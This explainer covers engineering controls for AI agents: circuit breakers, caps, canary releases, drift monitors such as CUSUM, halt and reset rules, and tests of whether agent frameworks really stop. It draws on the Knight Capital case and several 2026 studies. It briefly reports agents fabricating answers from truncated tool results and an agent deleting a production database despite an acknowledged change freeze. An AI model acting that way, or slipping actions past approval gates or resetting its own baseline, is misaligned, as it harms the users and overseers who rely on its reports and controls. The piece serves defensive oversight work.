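# Circuit breakers, blast-radius limits and canary deployment for AI agents in finance, healthcare and infrastructure

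## What these controls are and where they come from

Circuit breakers, blast-radius limits and canary deployment are engineering controls that limit the damage an automated system does when it goes wrong. Engineers developed them for electrical wiring, stock exchanges and large websites. Banks, hospitals and infrastructure operators now have a new use for them, because AI agents issue payments, edit records and reconfigure servers faster than people can review the work. The controls are designed on the assumption that an agent will sometimes be wrong, and they do not make it more accurate.

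An agent is an AI model that carries out a task by choosing and calling tools, by default without a person approving each step. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) lists the usual parts as a large language model, external tools and data sources, a memory and a planning workflow. An action is a tool call that changes something outside the agent. Paying an invoice or editing a drug dose in a hospital record is an action, but looking up the dose is not. Many organisations chain agents into a pipeline, where each agent's output is the next one's input. A run is one execution of an agent or pipeline, from when someone gives it a task to when it stops.

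### Why an agent's mistake spreads

A clerk who misreads an invoice may notice the mistake at the second payment, but an agent, like any software, repeats it at machine speed until something stops it. Delegating parts of a task to several other agents makes this worse, because a single faulty plan may start many runs at once and the agents that receive the work often treat it as correct.

*Cascading failures in agentic AI*, a guide by the security vendor Adversa AI, gives an invented example in which a customer types a garbled amount, "$100,0". The planning agent turns it into $1,000, and the transfer agent prepares that sum. The compliance agent, still working from the original figure, finds it under the $500 limit, and the risk agent approves because compliance approved. The money leaves after six seconds, and no step compares the payment with the request.

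The blog post *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4* (2026) summarises MAS-FIRE, a study in which researchers injected 15 types of fault into multi-agent systems. Linear pipelines were extremely vulnerable, while designs that loop back over their own work showed 79 to 91 percent resilience. On one of the faults, blind trust between agents, GPT-5 scored 6.3 percent and DeepSeek-V3 scored 70.6 percent, which the post attributes to GPT-5's stricter compliance. Both models are now old, but the result is a reason not to assume that a more capable model is safer in a multi-agent system.

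### The controls and their origins

An electrical circuit breaker opens when the current through it rises past a set level, before the wiring overheats, and stays open until someone resets it. Stock exchanges borrowed the name after 19 October 1987, when the Dow Jones Industrial Average lost 22.6 percent in a day. A US presidential commission recommended trading halts, and the exchanges introduced them in 1988. Michael Nygard brought the idea to software in his 2007 book *Release It!*. His breaker counts failed calls to another service and, past a threshold, immediately refuses further calls so that they do not pile up. In *Preventing Cascading Failures in AI Agents*, the developer Will Velida describes a version in a standard Microsoft library that by default opens when 10 percent of calls in a 30-second period fail.

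For agents, a circuit breaker is an automatic mechanism that blocks further actions when a measured signal crosses a threshold, until someone resets it. In TokenOps, a cost-control tool from Microsoft, a breaker that trips during a run refuses all later calls on that run until an operator resumes it. Microsoft treats halting as the last resort, because a false trip, which halts a legitimate run, causes the outage the operator was trying to avoid. Nygard's choice of signal also needs rethinking for agents, because his breaker counts failed calls, and an agent that pays the wrong supplier makes calls that succeed.

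A cap is a fixed limit on the number, value, rate or scope of actions, such as the daily withdrawal limit on a bank card. It applies whether or not anything looks wrong. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, advises customers to set budget limits per task and per day, and to enforce them at the gateway between the agent and its tools. A kill switch lets a person or a supervising system stop an agent outright, like the emergency-stop button on a factory machine. It works only as fast as that person or system decides to use it. When a fault produces no visible signal, a breaker doesn't trip and nobody uses the kill switch, but a cap still applies. However, a cap lets every faulty action through until the limit is reached.

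Blast radius, literally the area an explosion damages, means how much one fault can damage before someone contains it. Cloud engineers adopted the term to describe dividing a service into separate regions and cells, so that one bad change takes down only its own part. Caps, narrow permissions and separation all reduce the blast radius.

Canary deployment means releasing a new version to a small share of real cases and widening the release only if it performs well. The name comes from the canaries that coal miners carried because carbon monoxide overcame the birds first. Canary deployment limits exposure to the new version but does not protect against faults in the version everybody already uses. Shadow mode is more cautious, because the system runs on live inputs while engineers record its outputs without acting on them. A digital twin is a simulated copy of a real system, updated with data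 from that system, on which engineers can try changes. Michael Grieves proposed the idea in 2002 for managing manufactured products, and NASA was using the name for simulated spacecraft by about 2010.

All of these controls depend on a person or system observing what the agent does. An independent monitor is a check that shares no inputs, code, credentials or model with the agents it monitors, or as little of these as possible. The more it shares, the greater the chance of a common-cause failure, in which one cause defeats several safeguards at once. A check meant to block actions also needs complete mediation, which means that every action must pass through it. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out this condition for computer security in 1975.

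### A bound on the damage

A simple inequality ties the controls together:

loss ≤ s × min(N, r × (t_detect + t_halt))

Here s is the loss per action, r the number of actions per unit of time, and N the cap on the number of actions. The detection time t_detect runs from the first faulty action until a person or system notices, and the halt time t_halt runs from then until the actions stop. An uncapped agent would take r × (t_detect + t_halt) faulty actions, so the cap matters only if N is smaller than that.

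If an agent wrongly issues two $50 refunds a second, and staff take ten minutes to notice and another minute to stop it, it will make 1,320 refunds and lose $66,000. A cap of 200 refunds limits the loss to $10,000, even if nobody notices all day.

| Control | What makes it act | Term it reduces |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit breaker | A signal past a threshold | t_detect and t_halt |
| Kill switch | A decision | t_halt |
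| Cap | Nothing; it always applies | N, r or s, depending on what it limits |
| Canary deployment | The release of a new version | r, because few cases reach the new version |
| Shadow mode, digital twin | A trial before release | s, which is zero while no action reaches the real system |
| Independent monitor | Its own reading of the actions | t_detect |

The bound is an upper limit if s and r are worst-case values, and an estimate if they are averages. It leaves out any harm from the halt itself and any later harm when other agents build on a wrong result.

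A halt or check can prevent harm only if it comes before the commit point, the moment after which the party that took an action can no longer withdraw it alone. For example, a clerk can delete a draft payment, but once the money has settled in another account, getting it back takes the recipient's cooperation or a court. The tianpan.co blog post *The Budget Cap That Fires After the Action Already Shipped* (2026) describes teams that praise a kill switch for firing fast and then face a queue of refund requests, because the harmful actions went out in the half-second before the cap took effect.

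The other condition is that the system has a safe state, in which it can halt without doing harm. A train can stop safely at a red signal, but an aircraft in flight and a ventilator with a patient attached have no safe state. For systems like these, shortening t_halt can increase the harm.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a US broker-dealer that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. The software that nearly ruined it used no AI, but it failed in a way an AI agent also could, by sending an enormous number of orders that were each valid on their own. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a US Securities and Exchange Commission settlement order, reconstructs the failure in detail. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

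Knight's order router, SMARS, split each customer's "parent" order into smaller child orders and sent those to trading venues. For a New York Stock Exchange programme due to start on 1 August, Knight wrote new router code that reused an old flag, which had once switched on a function named Power Peg that Knight no longer used. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the eight servers, so on the eighth the flag still switched on Power Peg. Power Peg had originally counted the shares it bought or sold and stopped when the parent order was full, but in 2005 Knight moved that counter to another part of the code and never retested Power Peg. When flagged orders reached the eighth server, it kept sending child orders even after the parent orders were full.

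The router produced about 4 million executions from 212 parent orders in about 45 minutes. This left Knight with unintended positions of roughly $3.5 billion long and $3.15 billion short, and it lost over $460 million. In the inequality, r was about 89,000 executions a minute and s about $115 per execution, a loss of roughly $10 million a minute.

Most of those 45 minutes were t_halt. From 8:01 that morning, an internal system had sent staff 97 e-mails with the error "Power Peg disabled", but nobody acted on them because Knight had not designed them as alerts. When the market opened at 9:30, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account that held unmatched trades, but they could not tell where it came from because several sources fed the account. Knight stayed connected to the market while its technologists searched for the cause. In one attempted repair, they removed the new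 code from the seven healthy servers, which set off Power Peg on those as well. The rate of loss probably rose at that point, so the averages used here likely overstate the losses in the first minutes.

A circuit breaker could have compared the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it, an obvious check that the SEC faulted Knight for lacking. Another part of Knight's system already had the information that the parent orders were filled. Even if it took a full minute to trip, a breaker based on that comparison would have held the loss to around $10 million. Knight used a similar control for certain strategies of one trading group, automatically shutting down trading when losses passed a limit.

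Knight also had a suitable cap, a $2 million limit on the gross position of the account with the unmatched trades, but had not linked it to anything that blocked orders. At the average pace, the position would have passed $2 million in about a second, after some 1,200 executions and a loss of perhaps $140,000. The main drawback of enforcing such a cap would have been false trips, because many kinds of trade passed through that account. Another cap, which automatically kept order prices within 9.5 percent of the market, did not help because it did not cover orders that arrived before the opening, as these 212 had.

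The case for canary deployment is less clear. Knight installed the code in stages, on a few servers at a time from 27 July. But the exchange's programme began only on 1 August, so the staged installation seems not to have tested the code on real orders. If Knight had sent only 1 percent of the flagged orders through at first, the same 45 minutes would have cost about $4.6 million. A digital twin would have caught the fault only if it copied the servers as they were. If Knight had built the twin from its deployment plan, the twin would have had the new code on all eight servers and the test would have missed the fault.

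Had Knight used a kill switch five minutes after the open, it would have lost about $50 million. Knight lacked a rule for using a switch more than it lacked the switch itself, and the SEC concluded that technology staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Knight's main risk screen showed positions only after trades had executed, displayed no limits and sent no alerts. It also lagged at high volume, so the same flood of trades that caused the loss also slowed the screen used to monitor it, a fair example of a common-cause failure. An alarm on the 97 e-mails could have given Knight almost an hour and a half of warning before the first bad trade.

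Stopping the router did not undo the trades, which were past their commit point, so Knight still had to get rid of the shares. The SEC (2013) later announced a $12 million settlement, its first enforcement action under the rule that requires brokers to control their access to markets. Knight had received a warning of sorts in October 2011, when one of its trading desks quoted prices from leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight then made that one system stop quoting after an execution, but did not ask whether its other systems needed a similar control.

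### How OWASP groups the controls

The closest thing to a common checklist for agents is the Top 10 for Agentic Applications (OWASP, 2025), which the Open Worldwide Application Security Project released in December 2025 with input from more than 100 researchers and practitioners. OWASP is a non-profit whose rankings of software risks are widely used. Entry ASI08 is "Cascading Failures", which *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a slide deck by one of the list's leaders, describes as a single fault or malicious event that spreads across linked agents. In its example, a security agent mistakes harmless traffic for an attack, and other agents trust the alert and shut down systems, causing an outage.

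According to Snyk's *Cascading Failures*, the entry covers how a fault spreads and leaves its origin to other entries. That is broader than the older engineering usage. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter on running large online services, uses the term only for failures that grow through positive feedback, as when one overloaded server fails and its load brings down the next. The $1,000 transfer would not meet that definition, because the error passes down the chain without growing. SC Media's *OWASP guides defenders on the new risks posed by AI agents* reports that OWASP's text lists feedback loops as one symptom, alongside rapid propagation and spread from one customer's systems to another's.

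Velida quotes all ten mitigations that OWASP lists for ASI08. The seventh, "blast-radius guardrails", includes "quotas, progress caps, circuit breakers between planner and executor". It groups caps with breakers, although only breakers depend on a signal. A separate item covers rate limiting and monitoring, with throttling or pausing when commands spread unusually fast, and another calls for tracking slow drift from normal behaviour.

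Two items, isolation and short-lived credentials for each task, limit what an agent can reach. Two more check an agent's decisions before they take effect, one through an external policy engine and the other through validation or human review of risky outputs. The most specific item is the digital twin, in which operators replay the past week's recorded actions in an isolated clone of the live environment and widen an agent's permissions only if the replay stays within preset blast-radius caps. The remaining two are designing for components that may be unavailable and keeping tamper-evident logs. Logs don't reduce any term in the inequality, but without them nobody can work out afterwards which actions to reverse.

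None of the ten items mentions canary releases. Kill switches appear under a different entry, ASI10 on rogue agents, and Velida's *Preventing Rogue AI Agents* quotes OWASP's advice to pair them with revoking the agent's credentials. The list is expert advice, with no measurements of how much each item helps, and following all of it takes work. When Velida checked his hobby project, a health-data chatbot, against the ten, it had a breaker and rate limits but no replay and no cap on tool calls per session. Nobody was monitoring the data it logged that would reveal drift.

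## Circuit breakers: when to halt an agent

A software circuit breaker sits between a program and the service it calls, and can be closed, open or half-open. A closed breaker lets calls through, as a closed electrical circuit lets current flow, and counts failures. In the design described on Microsoft's *circuit breaker* page, the breaker opens if failures pass a threshold within a set period. It then refuses further calls and starts a timer. When the timer runs out, the breaker becomes half-open and lets a trial call through. It closes if that call succeeds and opens again if it fails.

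Microsoft's standard library sets a breaker's open period at five seconds and its default failure threshold at 10 percent. If 20 of an agent's 200 calls to a payment service fail within half a minute, the breaker blocks all calls for five seconds and then lets one through. *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* (2026) gives each of an agent's tools its own breaker and sends work to another tool while that breaker is open. A tool that recovers gets its traffic back gradually, over several successful calls. AWS's *Circuit breaker pattern* adds that administrators should be able to force a breaker open or closed by hand.

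These breakers protect an agent when one of its tools fails. If the agent itself malfunctions, protecting everyone else requires a breaker that can block its actions before they take effect, and a signal that something is wrong with the agent.

Some papers use "circuit breaker" to mean something else. *The Semantic Training Gap* (2026) uses it for a cap that stops an agent after three rounds of tool calls per question. Andy Zou and colleagues use it for an unrelated training method that makes a language model break off harmful output.

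### Why counting errors misses agent faults

An error count misses bad data from a tool, just as it misses a payment to the wrong supplier, because the call succeeds. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) tested four agents on 30 tasks using real files, databases and a local web server, with one of nine faults introduced into a tool call in each run. Of 2,100 runs, 17.3 percent ended with the agent stating a wrong answer as fact. The worst fault was a truncated result, which looks like a normal one. It led to a fabricated answer in 38.3 percent of runs, compared with 15.3 percent when the system refused access. One agent added up half the rows and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the true figure was $48,750.

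A breaker that counts errors would have mostly halted runs that did not end in fabrication. When faults persisted, agents retried a visibly failing call three or more times in 129 runs, and only 7 percent of those ended in fabrication, compared with 20.7 percent of the 1,322 runs with one retry or none. A breaker set to trip on the third retry would therefore have tripped in about 9 of the roughly 290 runs that ended in fabrication. Kaynar and colleagues also tried a monitor, built on a stronger model, that began checking an agent's steps after an error appeared. It cut fabrication from 17.3 to 10.8 percent overall, but it never acted in 224 of the 324 runs with truncated data.

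The four agents are weaker than today's best, so current rates may be lower. But DeepSeek-V4, which fabricated least overall, still fabricated in 27.2 percent of its runs with truncated data. In *AgentCheck*, Mazumder and Lia (2026) saw the same pattern with five agents and 12 types of fault. The agents usually failed by confidently using wrong tool output, and crashed less often. Retrying raised the weakest agent's success rate on some timeout faults from 30 to 100 percent. With stale data, that agent succeeded only 30 or 40 percent of the time, whatever they tried.

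### Other signals

An agent stuck in a loop is fairly easy to detect because it keeps making the same call. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a scan of the code of 6,549 agent projects, which found 68 confirmed loops with no reliable way to end, spread across 47 projects. The main agent frameworks offer a limit on turns, but developers can leave it out or put it outside the loop it should stop. In one project, the loop ran for as long as the model kept requesting web searches, and every round made the message history longer. A breaker on repeated calls needs exceptions for legitimate repetition, such as checking a delivery every minute.

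Unusual spending is often a sign of the same fault. *SPOQ* (2026), which describes a system for running teams of coding agents, reports that one runaway agent used about $15 of tokens before anyone noticed. It recommends a warning at 80 percent of the budget, throttling at 90 and a halt at 100, which acts as a cap. Token spending is a poor measure of harm, however, because an agent can order a million-dollar transfer with a few cents' worth of tokens. A breaker that trips on a high rate of actions suits faults like Knight Capital's, but it won't stop a single large mistake, and it may halt legitimate activity on busy days such as payday.

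A contract here is a written rule that a step's output must satisfy. For example, an invoice total must equal the sum of its lines, and the payee must be on an approved list. A contract check can trip on the first faulty action, before the commit point, but only if someone has written the rule that the action breaks. The remaining signal, drift, needs no such rule. A monitor records the agent's normal behaviour and trips when the agent moves too far from that baseline.

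None of these signals halts anything by itself. Knight had a $2 million limit but never linked it to its orders. *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight* (2026) examined version 0.2.16 of LangChain, a widely used agent framework, and found that none of its built-in stopping conditions responds to a safety warning. A second model can review each step and raise objections, but the agent receives them only as advice. *Bounded Loops* (2026) describes a July 2025 case in which an agent deleted a production database during a freeze on changes. The agent had acknowledged the freeze, but no software enforced it.

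### CUSUM and the choice of threshold

Drift may be too small to notice in any single action. The standard tool for detecting it is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954 for industrial inspection. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues for applying methods of this kind to deployed language models. CUSUM keeps a running total:

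S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − k), with S_0 = 0; trip when S_t exceeds h

Here x_t is a score for how unusual the latest action is, k is an allowance set a little above the average score for normal actions, and h is the threshold. Normal actions usually score below k, so the total keeps falling back to zero. If the scores rise even slightly above k and stay there, the total climbs.

Suppose an agent issues refunds, x_t is how many standard deviations each refund is above the usual amount, and k = 0.5. Values of x_t of 1.2, 0.3, 1.6 and 0.9 bring the total to 0.7, 0.5, 1.6 and 2.0. If the agent then starts overpaying by one standard deviation on average, a single refund of that size doesn't look odd, because about one normal refund in six is at least that large. But the total rises by about 0.5 per refund, so it passes h = 5 after about ten refunds.

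A higher h means fewer false trips and slower detection. The table gives averages for an agent that issues two refunds a second.

| h | Refunds before a false trip | Time before a false trip | Refunds before it detects the overpayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 940 | 8 minutes | 10 |
| 10 | 141,000 | 20 hours | 20 |
| 15 | 21 million | 4 months | 30 |

The figures come from a standard approximation by the statistician David Siegmund. Each step down the table lets through ten more bad refunds and makes false trips about 150 times rarer. *Trivium* (2026) relies on the same relation, in which the delay grows in proportion to the threshold and is shorter for larger changes. At $50 a refund, ten more cost at most $500, so a high threshold seems worth the added loss.

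The trade-off relies on an approximation that assumes the scores are independent and normally distributed around a known average. Agents often violate these assumptions. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) points out that nobody knows in advance how a generative model's output is distributed under normal conditions. There may be no normal period to learn this from. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) studied models whose answers get worse as a conversation grows. In one replay, the best monitor detected 6.7 percent of changes with a 5 percent false-alarm target, which is hardly better than chance. The decline had started at the first turn, before the monitor could establish a baseline.

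*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) tested CUSUM on 2,823 runs, mostly by small models. At each step, a simple predictor estimates the next measurements of the agent's text, tool use and confidence, and x_t reflects its error. Dubey set h using only healthy runs, at a level that the running total exceeded in only a small share of them. The monitor detected 48 to 100 percent of loops, depending on the dataset, but at most 20 percent of cases where a tool returned the wrong document. It also needed separate calibration for each model. When calibrated on one model, it did no better than chance on another and flagged 75 percent of that model's healthy runs.

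Fixed checks did better than the CUSUM monitor on the same tasks. Dubey wrote a program that recomputed each stated total from the tool results and confirmed that the agent had made every required call. It caught 96 percent of failures and flagged none of the 63 healthy runs, while the CUSUM monitor caught 54 percent and flagged 11 healthy runs. On 120 new runs, the checks caught 93 percent of failures and flagged none of the 64 healthy runs. The tasks favoured the checks because they had totals that a program can recompute. Even with no false trips in 127 healthy runs, the true false-trip rate could still be about 2 percent, which would be far too high where faults are rare.

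### Why most alarms about rare faults are false

Suppose one run in 10,000 is bad, and a detector catches 95 percent of bad runs and wrongly flags 1 percent of good ones. In a million runs, it catches 95 of the 100 bad ones but also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 good ones. Only 95 of its 10,094 alarms, or about 0.9 percent, are correct. People who get about a hundred false alarms for every true one tend to stop checking the alarms.

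Catching every bad run would raise the share of correct alarms only to 1 percent, because nearly all the alarms come from good runs. For half the alarms to be correct, the detector could flag no more than about one good run in 10,500. Another option is to halt only when a second, equally accurate detector also flags the run. If their errors are independent, about 47 percent of halts are correct, but 10 percent of bad runs are missed. Two detectors that share a baseline tend to make the same errors, in which case the second adds little.

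Coding agents are an easier case, because their runs fail often. In *StopLoss*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, also called StopLoss, on finished runs. It reads an agent's last three steps at intervals and halts the run if failure looks likely. They set its threshold to halt at most 5 percent of the runs that would have succeeded. On one benchmark, it halted 3 of 306 successful runs and 6 of 119 failing ones, so two in three halts were correct. If only one run in 10,000 failed, about one in 2,000 halts would be correct at the same rates.

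On a second, harder benchmark, StopLoss halted about 40 of 144 good runs, or 28 percent, so the 5 percent limit did not carry over to new tasks. The cost per solved task still fell by 24 percent, because the halted runs would have been expensive to finish. In one setting, Claude Opus 5 predicted failure better than any other detector, but its checks cost $127 and raised the cost per solved task by about a third.

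Two other tests from 2026 also start from the share of good runs the operator is willing to lose. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) fixes that share and then catches as many failing runs as it can. In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that reads a model's internal activations from the first round. With a target of keeping 90 percent of good runs, it saved 1.5 to 8.8 times as much computation as the best method with a single checkpoint. Losing one good run in ten may be acceptable when it wastes only computing time, but it would not be for payroll. *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (2026) argues for judging an alarm together with the action that follows it, and I think the payroll case shows why.

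### The Maat study

Maat is a proprietary product that checks contracts between the agents in a pipeline. According to *Maat* (Elina, 2026), a September study from the company behind it, the product compares each handoff between agents with a versioned list of what the workflow allows, such as price limits, approved providers and tax rules. The check uses no language model. Maat has seven gates, which check, for example, that required fields are present and that names and amounts stay the same between handoffs. One gate is a circuit breaker for agents that keep failing. In an insurance case, Maat halted a payout of €1,310 where the contract allowed €810.

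Elina tested Maat in 522 trials across six simulated workflows, all using Claude Haiku 4.5. She put errors into the data the agents relied on, then ran each workflow with Maat off, with warnings only, and with Maat able to halt the work. She scored the results using a fixed list of seven checks.

The first version of the paper reported that scores improved by 2.9 to 26.5 percent in all six workflows. An audit after publication found that three of the scoring programs gave full marks to any early halt, so false alarms counted as catches. Elina withdrew the claim, rescored the saved transcripts and reviewed all 94 halts by hand. Forty-five stopped errors she had planted, 13 stopped errors she had not planted, and one was a reasonable request for help. The other 35 (37 percent) were false alarms on correct work.

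| Workflow | Agents | Trials | Halts | False alarms | Score change, justified halts only | Score change, other halts counted as failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business sales and invoicing | 6 | 75 | 20 | 8 | +29.1% | −15.9% |
| Hospital triage | 10 | 75 | 22 | 17 | +11.1% | −60.8% |
| Software development | 12 | 75 | 7 | 3 | +0.8% | −23.1% |
| Business process discovery | 12 | 90 | 5 | 0 | +7.7% | +7.7% |
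| E-commerce | 15 | 135 | 18 | 1 | +10.6% | +8.3% |
| Health insurance | 10 | 72 | 22 | 6 | +19.1% | −21.1% |

The first score column leaves out every trial in which Maat halted without a verified reason, so it overstates Maat's performance. The hospital figure uses only 9 of the 25 pairs of trials. Maat made four of the six workflows worse by the stricter measure in the last column. Some false alarms came from simple oversights, such as treating a patient's empty allergy list as missing work.

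In a separate test, the circuit breaker never tripped on a healthy pipeline and always tripped on an agent that Elina had engineered to fail chronically. It cut costs by about 37 percent compared with letting that agent run on, a saving that exists only while an agent is failing. (The match with the 37 percent of false alarms is a coincidence.) This shows that the breaker's logic works on persistent faults of the kind it measures. The test gives no detection rate for intermittent faults or for wrong actions that look like successes. It also doesn't show how often real agents fail chronically, which an operator would need to know to estimate how many trips will be correct.

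The clean result on the healthy pipeline also did not reveal a serious fault in the breaker. In the six workflows, 22 of the 35 false alarms arose because the breaker kept its state from earlier trials. This put Maat into its strictest mode, which required a record of where each piece of data came from. A bug then made it overlook records that the agents had supplied. Elina has since fixed the bugs and replayed the saved outputs, but has not reported a new live run.

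### Slowing, restricting and pausing

A false trip does less harm if the first response is mild. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, Google DeepMind, December 2025) proposes but does not test tiered breakers for markets in which AI agents trade with one another. The triggers include a rapid rise in transactions between agents, one group taking an unusual share of resources, and a burst of newly made tools. The mildest response slows particular agents or parts of the market by raising their transaction costs or limiting their rate of calls. A stronger one quarantines agents and puts strict quotas on their resources. The strongest pauses all non-essential activity across the system.

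An operator could apply tiers to the refund agent's CUSUM, slowing the agent when the total passes 10 and pausing it when the total passes 15. Based on the table's figures, false alarms would slow the agent a little more than once a day and pause it about three times a year. Real overpayments would slow it after about 20 refunds, and it would then issue refunds at the lower rate until it was paused.

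In a pipeline, pausing one agent also stops the agents that depend on it. *Recursive Governance* (2026) simulated an inventory of 17 agents in which the failure of one blocked six others. It labels the blocked agents by their distance from the failure, so staff know where to look first. An operator should count blocked agents as part of the disruption a false trip causes.

### Resetting a breaker

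The half-open state works for an ordinary service because a successful call is good evidence that the service has recovered. A successful trial payment is little evidence that an agent has recovered, because the payment can go through even if the payee is wrong. A better trial is to hold one proposed payment before its commit point and compare it with the invoice.

Whether a reset should be automatic depends on the fault. *Wactorz* (2026), a system whose agents run code written by a language model, restarts crashed agents automatically, with delays that grow to up to an hour. Its designers reason that most outages are temporary, and that an agent shut down for good would stay down until someone noticed. If an agent's code fails to compile, the system reports the problem to the user instead of restarting the agent. Automatic restarts suit crashes, which are visible and mostly harmless. After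 a run of wrong payments, an automatic restart may produce more of them, so TokenOps's rule of waiting for an operator is safer.

*Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (Fernandez, 2026) distinguishes transient halts from persistent ones. A halt is transient if the drift measure falls back below its threshold within a set window, and persistent otherwise. Software may try to recover from a transient halt. A persistent halt goes to a named person, who decides whether to resume, refuse or recalibrate, and signs the decision with a cryptographic key that the system doesn't hold.

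The system may not change its own baseline, because an agent that could redefine "normal" could clear any halt without fixing anything. A self-adjusting baseline can also defeat the breaker by accident. In *Autonomous Topology Mutation* (2026), an early version of the software kept recalculating its overload threshold from recent data, so under sustained overload the threshold rose with the load and the trigger never fired. The fix was to set the threshold during the first 20 readings and then freeze it. However, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) found in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* that a frozen baseline flags agents that have legitimately learned something, while an adaptive baseline misses a change that is slow enough. A frozen baseline therefore needs occasional updates, which Fernandez's rule leaves to a person outside the system.

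The window needs to be set separately for each model, based on how long that model takes to drift. Fernandez ran six open models under conditions designed to make them drift. Five crossed the threshold, after 151 to 264 steps on average, and the largest did not cross it within 500 steps. He recommends a window of at most half the measured time, which is 132 steps for the slowest of the five. That window would be almost as long as the fastest model's average time to drift.

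In a simulation, software recovery resolved 2,012 of 3,812 halts and signed decisions resolved the other 1,800. A preset rule made those decisions in place of a person, and under the default settings it approved all 1,800, so the simulation can't show whether people would decide well. A signature proves who restarted an agent, but a person who approves every request gives no more protection than a timer that restarts the agent automatically.

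Maat's 22 alarms from leftover state suggest that a reset should also clear the breaker's own counters, with a copy saved for the investigation. Staff should also check what the agent did around the time of the halt, because *Stop Means Stop* (2026) found that actions can still take effect after a framework reports that a run has stopped.

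## Whether a stopped agent has really stopped

When a breaker trips or a person cancels a run, the agent framework has to stop it. The framework is the software library that calls the model, executes the tools the model chooses and tracks the run. If the framework reports that a run has stopped while a payment is still being sent, t_halt has not ended.

*Stop Means Stop*, a July 2026 paper by the independent researcher Sajjad Khan, sets out what an operator takes for granted about a stop:

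- While a run waits for approval, none of its actions takes effect.
- A rejected action never takes effect.
- When a run resumes, no action takes effect twice.
- After the framework reports a cancellation or a timeout, nothing more from that run takes effect.

An action takes effect at its commit point, so an agent can keep computing during a pause as long as it sends nothing out. No framework formally promises all of this, but framework makers encourage the assumption. OpenAI, for example, tells developers in its guide that a run "pauses until you approve or reject it".

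### Six frameworks, tested without a model

Khan tested six open-source frameworks without using a model, because whether a stop works depends on the framework. For each assumption, Khan wrote the smallest workflow that could break it. Each workflow included a tool that added a line to a log at its commit point, so the log recorded when each action took effect and how many times.

| Framework | Parallel action took effect during an approval pause | Earlier action repeated on resume | Action took effect after cancellation | Action took effect after a timeout |
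|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Yes | Yes | On a worker thread | Yes |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | On a worker thread | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | On a worker thread | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | On a worker thread | No |
| CrewAI | No approval gate | Not tested | Yes | Timeout reported late |

All five frameworks with an approval gate let a parallel action run while the gated action awaited approval. CrewAI has no such gate, because it asks for human feedback only after a tool has run.

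LangGraph repeats actions because it resumes by restarting the interrupted node, a block of code in the workflow, from the beginning. Anything the node did before asking for approval happens again. The three frameworks that passed this test save finished work. In *When Routine Operations Break Architectural Pattern Relationships in LLM Agent Harnesses*, Xia, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe a programming task in which they put a finished edit and one awaiting approval into the same node, which LangGraph's documentation advises against. After the approval, the finished edit ran a second time and the code no longer compiled.

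Whether a tool can be cancelled depends on how it runs, which an operator can't see. Python can interrupt a tool written as asynchronous code, which regularly hands back control, but not one that runs on a separate worker thread. JavaScript could not interrupt even the asynchronous version. Timeouts varied most between frameworks. CrewAI reported a timeout only after the tool had finished and its action had taken effect. OpenAI's SDK doesn't allow a timeout on a tool that it could not stop, which shows that a framework can be designed to avoid this problem.

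Khan generated 1,000 random LangGraph workflows to find out which actions take effect during an approval pause. Each workflow had three to eight nodes, including one approval gate and one to three actions. In each round, LangGraph runs every node that is ready and waits for all of them to finish before starting the next round. All 577 actions in the same round as the gate took effect during the pause. None of the 694 actions in later rounds did, whether they were behind the gate (363) or on a parallel branch (331).

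This kind of failed stop therefore lets through only actions that were already under way. If an agent is wrongly issuing two $50 refunds a second, one or two more after the halt add little to the loss. But if a person is deciding on a single million-dollar transfer and it goes through after the halt, the full million is lost.

### One refund, step by step

Suppose a customer asks for a $50 refund. The developer has built a LangGraph workflow in which one node asks a supervisor for approval while a parallel node calls the payment tool.

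1. LangGraph starts both nodes in the same round.
2. The approval node asks for a decision and suspends itself.
3. The payment node carries on, because the suspension covers only the approval node. It sends the refund and the payment company accepts it, which is the commit point.
4. The round ends, and LangGraph reports that the run is waiting for approval.
5. The supervisor rejects the refund. LangGraph records the rejection, but the customer already has the money.

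The refund goes out before the approval request reaches anyone, so a faster supervisor would not help. When Khan ran this layout with a real web request in place of the refund, the web request arrived 512 milliseconds before a scripted rejection.

In another layout, a single node sends the refund and then asks for approval. When a supervisor approves, the node runs again and sends a second refund, so the customer gets $100 in total unless the payment company spots the duplicate. If a supervisor cancels a run while the payment tool is working on its own thread, the refund can go out after the screen shows the run as cancelled.

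Putting the payment after the approval should make it wait, as all 363 such actions did in the random workflows, but this works only if the developer decides the order. In many agents, the model decides which tools to call and can issue several calls in one turn. In OpenAI's SDK, the call that needs approval waits, but another call from the same turn can go ahead. A supervisor might reject a refund after the agent has already emailed the customer that the money is on its way.

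### How often models trigger the failure

Khan next measured how often real models issue an action and a harmless lookup in the same turn, using ten tasks written for the purpose, with 100 runs each. GPT-4o did so in 14 percent of runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4 percent. Khan then connected four models to LangGraph and tested them on three of these tasks, with 300 runs per model. An action took effect during the approval pause in 215 of the 1,200 runs: 133 with GPT-4o, 56 with Llama 3.3 70B, 26 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none with DeepSeek's model.

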